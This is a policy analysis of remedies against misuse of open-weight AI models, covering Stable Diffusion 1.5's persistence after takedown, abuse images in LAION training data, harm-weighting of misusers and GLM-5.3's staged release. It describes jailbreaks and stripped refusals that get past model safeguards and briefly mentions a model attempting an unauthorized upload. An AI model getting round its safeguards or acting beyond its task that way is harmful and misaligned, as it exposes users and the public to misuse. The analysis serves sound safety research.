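Someone who can't use an inference provider can rent a machine with the necessary chips from a cloud company by the hour, download the weights and run the model with free software. CAISI and Irregular both ran GLM-5.2 without an inference provider for legitimate purposes, but a criminal group with a competent engineer could do much the same.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the four H200s that GLM-5.2 needs at 4 bits cost $12 an hour, or about $2,000 a week. The 11 chips for the 2.4-trillion-weight model cost about $5,500 a week. A ransomware group expecting a large payment could easily afford either. A teenager who wanted to try an attack out of curiosity probably couldn't, and would also have to learn how to set up the machine.

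On a rented machine, the customer chooses the weights, the filters and whether to keep any logs. The cloud company knows the account, the payment details and how heavily the chips are used, but it doesn't normally inspect what the customer's program is doing. It could add an obstacle that inference providers can't by checking customers' identities before renting out enough chips to run a very large model. Honest customers, such as someone training a weather model, would have to go through the check too.

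Providers and cloud companies also can't cut off a capability once it reaches a model small enough to run on people's own computers. Developers can make such a model by distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers. Solaiman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models performed relatively well for their size and could run on one chip, and that the version with 8 billion weights could run on a personal computer. Distillation doesn't transfer everything, and it is uncertain whether it would transfer the ability to carry out something as demanding as a multi-stage cyberattack. If it did, anyone with a laptop could use that ability, and dropping the large model would have delayed them only until the small one appeared.

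## What happened when these remedies were tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator with about a billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Between October 2022 and August 2024, companies and researchers tried a takedown request, a filtered successor, an appeal to hosting sites and finally deletion of the official page. In early 2025, people were still downloading the model more than three million times a month.

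### A disputed release

According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, the company Runway ML released version 1.5 in October 2022. The model built on Runway's earlier work with a research group at a Munich university, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images on the web. The non-profit LAION had compiled the index with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

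Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c posted the request on the model's page, flagged the page as disputed and asked Stability AI and Runway to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, that the model was under the OpenRAIL-M licence, and that Runway was grateful for the donated computing. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

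Even a successful complaint would probably have come too late. During the argument, one participant posted the command to download the whole model, and another had already adapted a demo to run the model on Google's notebook service. A third quoted the licence, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model and anything built from it.

Some participants suspected that Stability AI had been holding 1.5 back until it could make sexual images harder to produce. One predicted that such restrictions would only lead to "fewer people deciding to upgrade".

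### The filtered successor

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 about a month after version 1.5 (Creative Bloq reproduces the announcement, dated 24 November 2022). Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the new version made larger and noticeably better pictures. But the company had also filtered sexual images out of its training data.

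The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explaining the removal: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW ("not safe for work") here means sexual content. A model that has learned from adult sexual images and innocent pictures of children can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Removing either set from the training data makes this much harder.

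Users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models. Users also complained that prompts naming a popular artist no longer produced that artist's style. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* describes this as the change that angered people most. Mostaque said that Stability AI had not removed the artists' work. It had replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt, and the new encoder's training data included far fewer artists and celebrities.

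The filter also removed images it wasn't meant to. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The reaction to 2.0 is therefore imperfect evidence of how users respond to safety filtering. A version whose filter removed only sexual images might have won over more users, but Stability AI didn't release one.

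Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, 13 days after announcing 2.0, and relaxed the filter on its training images. A classifier had given each image a probability of being unsafe, and the filter dropped every image above a set threshold. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability AI trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the original threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98. An image rated 40% likely to be unsafe would have been missing from 2.0's training data but could appear in 2.1's.

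Stability AI said that the looser filter still removed adult content and made fewer mistakes. It must also have let in some sexual images that the classifier was less than 98% sure about. Even the stricter filter may have missed some. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, one user reported after an informal test that it was "trivial" to produce sexual images with 2.0.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a safety checker, a separate classifier that looks for sexual content in finished pictures, but the standard software loaded 2.0 without one. The same user attached the 1.5 checker to 2.0 to protect a Twitter bot. Someone running a public bot has good reason to do this, but according to a participant in the Runway thread, people using private machines had worked out how to switch the checker off soon after version 1.4 was released.

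Filtering the training data also didn't stop people from training 2.0 further on the kinds of images that had been removed. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, and compared the model to a pizza base on which people could put their own toppings. Thorn took a similar view of 1.5, concluding that even if its developers had cleaned their data properly, the benefit would have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained it further had also cleaned theirs.

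### The abuse images in the training data

On 20 December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. The team compared fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, then used similarity searches and classifiers to find more candidates for outside organisations to verify. The researchers did not view the material themselves, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

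Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gives a total of more than 1,000 abuse images, roughly one in five million entries in the index. Stability AI and its partners had trained on only part of that index. It is unclear how much these images added to what 1.5 could do, because the model could also combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Retraining it without the abuse images would have been right for the victims' sake, but might not have removed its ability to generate such images.

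Version 2.0 had been out for more than a year by then, yet the Stanford report still described 1.5 as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the more filtered versions. The requirement in 1.5's OpenRAIL-M licence to use the latest version had evidently not persuaded them to switch.

Thiel wanted hosting sites to stop distributing models based on 1.5 that had no safeguards. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he told Fortune (2023), naming Civitai as a site that lacked protection against images of children.

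LAION withdrew its index at once. It republished a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, after deleting more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images. Hugging Face still hosted someone else's copy of what appeared to be the original index, and disabled access to it after Thorn reported it. None of this changed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on the old data.

Runway's page for 1.5 also stayed up for another eight months. In *Legal issue(s)*, Champandard made a separate request to remove it, arguing that Runway had no right to release the model under OpenRAIL-M and that Hugging Face should declare the licence void. This didn't get the page removed either.

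### Runway deletes its copy

ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. That puts the removal on 29 August 2024, 22 months after the model's release. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained.

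Both accounts could be true, but the timing suggests that Harris's question at least sped up the decision. Hugging Face told Harris and his co-author that it had not taken the model down itself. Thorn found no sign that GitHub, Civitai or the people who had uploaded copies there took similar action.

A group of volunteers soon uploaded 1.5 to the same hub, under an account they described as holding "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". They last changed the files on 7 September, nine days after the deletion. Comfy-Org, the organisation behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, posted an archive copy for "technical & accessibility reasons", such as testing old models. It noted that one file had the same hash as Runway's original. It also offered a half-precision file, which a search for only the original's hash would miss.

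The deletion mainly caused inconvenience. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to fine-tune the model and couldn't find the licence form. The first reply pointed to the volunteers' copy. Fixing derivatives was almost as easy. CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, proposed changing two lines of sample code on the page for Hyper-SD, a ByteDance project that speeds up image generators. Another copy, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as a mirror of Runway's page, was still up in August 2026.

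### The successor disappears too

Some time after Runway's deletion, Stability AI's Hugging Face pages for versions 2.0 and 2.1 also disappeared. The company doesn't appear to have explained why. It had released newer models by then, so this may have been routine cleanup.

People who had adopted the more filtered versions now had the same problem as users of 1.5 and solved it the same way. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user missed the model's colours and "creative freedom" and asked for its return. Others pointed to mirrors, and a volunteer set up a Space where people could use it online. One surviving mirror reproduces Stability AI's original instructions, but the sample code loads the model from the company's deleted page, so anyone who copies it gets an error. Microsoft still listed 2.1 in its catalogue in March 2026.

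This was a small setback for safety. Stability AI had built 2.x as the more careful alternative to 1.5, and a search for either on Hugging Face now turns up mainly copies uploaded by third parties.

### What the numbers show

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face a few months after Runway's deletion. It gives a combined figure of 5 million a month for 1.5 and SDXL, a larger Stability AI model from 2023, so SDXL had about 2 million at most. Since 1.5 and SDXL were the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion there, every 2.x version presumably had fewer.

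| Model on Hugging Face | Downloads in a month | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Over 3 million | Around January 2025 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 1.5, volunteers' copy | 3.77 million | April 2025 | Hugging Face |
| 1.5 for inpainting, volunteers' copy | 3.31 million | April 2025 | Hugging Face |
| 1.5, a copy with an empty description page | 9,410 | April 2025 | Hugging Face |
| Any 2.x version | Under about 2 million | Around January 2025 | Inferred from Hawkins and colleagues |
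| Flux.1-dev, a newer rival | 1.1 million | Around January 2025 | Hawkins and colleagues |

Automated traffic probably inflates these counts, as it does others on the site. The inpainting version, which redraws only part of a picture, had 88% as many downloads as the main model but about a ninth as many "likes". There is also no matching count for Runway's page just before the deletion, so some users may have given up. But the deletion didn't make 1.5 scarce, and 2.x had not overtaken it.

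Hawkins and colleagues also examined the models that people had built from Stable Diffusion and Flux, an image generator that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They searched Hugging Face and Civitai, left out rarely downloaded models, and judged from names and descriptions which ones were meant to imitate a real person. They counted 810 such models among 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives (7.3%) and 1,271 among 4,358 Flux derivatives (29%). On Civitai, the Flux imitations had about 722,000 downloads after five months, nearly as many as the 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion ones since the site opened in 2022.

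Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024. Runway's deletion came at the end of that month, too late to explain much of the rise, but the release of Flux fits the timing well. People making these models apparently moved to Flux because it made better pictures. The study doesn't separate 1.5 from the other versions of Stable Diffusion, so it can't show how many of them had ever tried 2.x. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, and 404 Media later found thousands of them on Hugging Face.

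Evidence on child abuse images is thinner, because the people who make these images hide what they do. In November 2024, Thorn reported that versions of 1.5 trained further on adult sexual content were still the most popular way to make such images in dark-web communities dedicated to abuse. AI images that looked like photographs made up only about 1% of the abuse files in the communities it sampled, but they were becoming more realistic.

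*Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, reports that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban members who use cloud services, for fear of leaving traces. The charity's analysts found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The report does not break its findings down by base model, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was designed for still pictures, so newer models probably account for most of that growth. Removing every copy of 1.5 today would therefore achieve less than it would have in 2023.

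### How much carries over to language models

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 case is most relevant to small language models. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 2 gigabytes, roughly half as much as a compressed 8-billion-weight language model. Volunteers can re-upload either model in minutes, and inference providers have little influence over either. DeepInfra had few Stable Diffusion 1.5 customers left to redirect, while downloads elsewhere numbered in the millions.

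Few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.2, because even its compressed files are nearly 190 times the size of 1.5's. Volunteers could still keep it online, but the main providers would cut off many more users by dropping it than Runway did by deleting 1.5's page.

Ordinary users also had a reason to resist version 2.0, because it filtered out sexual content that many adults wanted for legal purposes. Hardly anyone would refuse a better language model because it knew less about making pathogens more dangerous. A successor without that knowledge should spread much more easily than 2.0 did, provided that filtering doesn't weaken the rest of the model as it weakened 2.0's pictures of people. Filtering out hacking skills would meet more resistance, since defenders want them too.

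Comfy-Org kept a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for testing, and fans of 2.1 kept copies because they liked its colours. People would probably mirror a popular language model for similar reasons, even if few of them wanted the dangerous part.

Anyone can see within seconds whether an image generator makes the forbidden picture. Users noticed within days what Stable Diffusion 2.0 had lost, and people fine-tuning it could tell at once when they had restored it. But someone without training in biology can't judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, so they would struggle to choose between copies or to know whether fine-tuning had restored the knowledge. This difficulty protects against amateurs more than experts. It also makes dangerous uploads harder for hubs to find, because no quick automated test would pick them out as AI Forensics' prototype picks out "nudify" apps. Hacking is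 closer to the image case, since an attack on a test machine either works or fails.

The legal and moral case for removal was also unusually strong for 1.5. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, researchers had found some in the training data, and offenders were known to be using the model. Yet copies remained on a leading US-based hub two years after Runway deleted its own. Hosts would have less reason to remove a language model that merely could help with a serious crime, unless a government ordered them to.

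## Are partial remedies worth having if determined users can avoid them?

Deleting Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not make the model hard to find, and determined misusers can get around most other remedies too. People who accept this disagree about whether partial remedies are worth having. Some argue that the safeguards that matter are those developers add before release. Others think obstacles and good defaults are worthwhile because most misusers don't try very hard. Still others think it depends on what a model lets people do that they couldn't do already.

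### The case for acting before release

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them after publishing them. Concordia AI and Z.AI build their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* around this asymmetry. A developer that is unsure about a model keeps both options open by waiting to publish the weights.

The argument against partial remedies is stronger because one skilled person can strip a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else. A safeguard that stops 99 misusers out of 100 may therefore not protect anyone for long if the hundredth shares their work. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. They would also treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model, because a closed service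 can still filter requests and ban customers.

They sort models into three zones. A developer can release a green model fully, should release a yellow one in stages or to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, they say mitigation has to shift to "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by the hosting sites, inference providers and other organisations that handle the copies. So even people who put the most weight on early action need the later remedies when it fails.

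Acting before release can easily fail. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Acting before release also does nothing about models that are already out.

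Concordia AI and Z.AI don't oppose open release. They support staged release and controlled downloads, which they say keep many of the benefits of openness, and cite a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They also recommend guard models, though they admit that anyone with the weights can bypass them. They rate filtering the training data among the most durable measures, and in *Deep Ignorance* it held up better than safeguards added later.

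### The case for friction and good defaults

The UK AI Security Institute and Bengio and colleagues see some value in obstacles that a motivated person can get round. Someone who impulsively asks for a fake nude of a classmate may give up when the website closes. Most firms that run models also don't want customers using the models for crimes, so they will usually accept a safer default if it has few drawbacks for them.

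The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and charities, published guidance in 2024 that divides safety work among model developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers. Each group can take steps the others can't, and can do so without the cooperation of criminals.

Supporters often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a stack has few gaps. If three safeguards each stop half of all attempts, and they fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets through. This describes a casual misuser fairly well, since they might meet a warning on a hub, a provider's filter and the model's own refusal, but not someone who avoids all three by downloading a copy with its refusals removed.

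It is plausible that most misuse is casual, but nobody has measured the share. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of criminal uses such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images remain limited. The claim is probably most accurate for fake images, where one click can cause harm, and least accurate for attacks on well-defended networks.

### The case for measuring added risk

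In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging a model by its marginal risk, which Zhang describes as how much it adds to the risk from what is already within reach. If an open-weight model can do only what cheap tools already do, withholding it protects almost nobody and keeps everyone else from using it.

Openness also has safety benefits. Outsiders can examine a model and report its faults, as Cohere did with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Defenders can use open models when closed services won't help them. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach after guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. But Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that the benefit of openness depends on people having the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

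The main difficulty is choosing what to compare a model with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on hardened software. The closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%, while the best other open-weight model listed, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%. The comparison with Kimi K3 is closer to a misuser's real choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their strongest models for this work. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with the closed models would make it seem to add nothing to what misusers can already do.

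Judging each release separately can also hide the cumulative rise in capability that the gpt-oss study warned about. If each new model were only 10% more capable than the best one available, seven releases would nearly double capability (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

These camps have moved closer together. Concordia AI and Z.AI now use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, with outside audits for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor were both in the writing group for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Zhang notes that the US telecommunications agency NTIA, which studied open weights in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute both recognise restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that neither has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The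 remaining disagreement is largely about quantities that nobody has measured well, chiefly how many misusers there are of each kind and how much damage each kind could do.

### A worked example with four kinds of user

Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish four kinds of people who might use an open-weight model:

- Ordinary users don't alter the weights. They rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks.
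- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can train a model fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

They don't estimate how many misusers each group contains, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers. Each one's weight is their expected harm, which combines their chance of success with the damage they would do if they succeeded. A set of partial remedies, such as default filters, hub removals and a guard model, stops 60% of the ordinary users, 20% of the skilled developers and nobody else.

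| Kind of user | Would-be misusers | Weight | Expected harm | Attempts prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 800 | 1 | 800 | 480 | 480 |
| Skilled developers | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 30 | 300 |
| Professional teams | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-resourced actors | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 16,300 | 510 | 780 |

The remedies prevent 51% of the attempts but only 4.8% of the expected harm. Stopping one of the ten well-resourced actors would prevent 1,000 units of harm, more than stopping all 510 of the others.

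The seemingly clear advantage of acting before release depends almost entirely on the weights. The next table keeps the same people and remedies.

| Weights, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors | Expected harm | Harm prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,340 | 540 | 40% |
| 1, 5, 25, 125 | 3,800 | 630 | 17% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 16,300 | 780 | 4.8% |
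| 10, 10, 100, 1,000 | 23,500 | 5,100 | 22% |

The first row roughly fits fake intimate images, since a teenager with a website can hurt a victim about as badly as an engineer can. The fourth fits an attack on a power grid, where unskilled people would nearly always fail. In the last row, the model makes ordinary users as dangerous as skilled developers, so friction prevents more than six times as much harm as in the fourth row, as long as it still works on those users.

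Developers already worry about a case like the one in the last row. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a model mainly helps novices, keeping them away from it is worth a lot, but a single shared copy without safeguards would also do more damage.

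The harm weights should also count only the harm that the model adds, since well-resourced actors might be able to do most of their harm without it. If the model accounts for all of the harm done by ordinary users, 80% of that done by skilled developers, 30% for professional teams and 5% for well-resourced actors, the weights change from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to 1, 8, 30 and 50. Total added harm falls to 3,700, and the remedies prevent 720 of it, or 19%. Anyone who accepts the marginal-risk argument for releasing a model should also rate partial remedies more highly, because both conclusions follow from giving less weight to the most capable misusers.

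Shared copies, by contrast, reduce the benefit of the remedies. If half of the people whom the remedies stopped later found a version without safeguards, the remedies would prevent 255 attempts instead of 510. Using the original harm weights, the prevented harm would fall from 780 to 390, or 2.4% of the total.

The percentage of harm a remedy prevents doesn't determine whether it is worth having. If a default filter has almost no drawbacks and prevents 780 of 16,300 units of harm, or about 5%, a developer should add it. The low percentage is a good reason not to treat the filter as a substitute for caution before release. A developer could still reasonably leave out a filter with too many false alarms.

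Measures taken before release may not stop the top ten either. By definition, they have resources comparable to a developer's, so they could probably train filtered-out knowledge back into a model. Pre-release measures are likely to matter most for the 40 professional teams, which can fine-tune a model but may struggle to gather good training material. Stopping half of those teams would prevent 2,000 units, over two and a half times as much as the partial remedies would.

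### How skilled are the misusers?

Recent evidence shows that misusers have different levels of skill, but not how many are at each level. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking, according to Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint. A jailbreak needs only a prompt, so once one member posts it, others can use it without understanding why it works. In August, Axios also reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Whoever ran that attack was probably not an impulsive beginner.

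Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about misusers unstated. One company may test whether a model helps a lone amateur while another has a state programme in mind, so their results can't be compared. Zhang proposes that developers describe the misuser before testing, by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These descriptions wouldn't show how many such people exist, but a developer who claims that a guard model makes a release safe would at least have to say whom it is supposed to stop.

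### Does an old capability lose its force?

A remedy that only delays misuse is worth more if the capability becomes less useful during the delay. Software exploits and biological knowledge differ greatly in this respect.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want. It stops working on a machine once the program's maintainers fix the flaw and the user installs the update. It still works on machines that haven't been updated, and the Ollama survey found that owners of exposed servers rarely updated them.

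A model that can find new flaws stays useful to attackers longer than any single exploit. Its advantage shrinks when defenders check the same programs with an equally good model and fix what they find. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. Defenders who can use the leading closed models have that lead time to find flaws first, but it is getting shorter. An old model can also remain useful to attackers because programmers keep writing software with new flaws and better tools can make the model more effective.

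Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't become outdated in this way, because the human body can't be patched like software. Society can still make the knowledge harder to use. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest requiring DNA manufacturers to check the sequences that customers order. This check would work equally well against someone using an old model, a copy with its safeguards removed or a textbook, whereas a successor model affects none of them. But vaccines, laboratories and laws take much longer to put in place than most software patches.

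A simple calculation shows how much a delay is worth. Suppose a capability becomes half as useful to misusers every *h* months, and a remedy stops them from using it for the first *d* months. The share of total harm that the delay prevents is

1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*).

If a capability's usefulness halves every six months, a six-month delay prevents half of the harm and a two-week delay prevents about 5%. If the capability stays equally useful for ten years, a six-month delay prevents 5% and a two-week delay about 0.4%. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody strengthens other defences in the meantime. They suggest that hub removals and late releases suit hacking better than biology. For biology, keeping the knowledge out of the first release matters much more, unless governments use the delay to build defences that last.

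An old model can also become unimportant without becoming harmless, once misusers can get the same help from a newer open-weight model.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Staged release is meant to give a developer time to find problems while it can still close access, before it releases the weights. Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3, using a two-week delay.

Z.ai had reason to hesitate because the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training, according to its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 hacking tasks in ExploitGym within a six-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. The two models share a base, so the whole gain came from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's skill at exploiting security flaws grew more than the company had intended.

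Accounts of the staged release differ slightly. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework describes vetted security partners testing the model first, then wider access through Z.ai's service, then release of the weights. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products from the day of its announcement, 14 August. Either way, people outside the company used the model before the weights were public.

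Early security partners can look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards. Early paying customers produce the large volume of ordinary requests needed to expose a rare fault. A fault as rare as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload would probably show up many times on a busy service, though somebody would still have to notice it. Z.ai could then have corrected the model for everyone at once.

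Two weeks is a short time to fix other people's software. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai and security teams in China had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of medium or high severity. Only 53, about 2%, were public at launch. Z.ai was keeping the others secret while it notified the affected projects, some of which may already have written fixes. Secrecy protects a project only until someone else examines the same code with an equally capable model, which anyone with the hardware could do once Z.ai published the weights.

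Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for months rather than two weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had access to a comparable model. They work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in showing that restricted access works, but the longer period clearly gave maintainers more time.

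The delay doesn't appear to have produced strong safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Refusals that fail this easily don't stop even casual misusers.

Z.ai's page for the model gives results on 16 benchmarks but none from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or what Z.ai changed. The company also announced the approximate release date before the evaluation had finished. It may have been willing to postpone the release, but it doesn't seem to have said what result would make it do so. A staged release would be more convincing if the developer set conditions in advance and published the weights only after meeting them. Those conditions could include fixing the most serious reported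 flaws and testing what the model can do after someone trains away its refusals.

Developers lose control of a model at the end of any staged release, as Z.ai has acknowledged, according to Axios. By early September, the page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a month, and other people had made 37 compressed versions.

Keeping GLM-5.3 closed would not have removed all the risk, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2, which has the same base. A well-resourced group could try to repeat Z.ai's training on GLM-5.2, but building the practice tasks would take considerable skill and money. That is much harder than downloading a finished model, and the difficulty might stop most of the 40 professional teams in the worked example.
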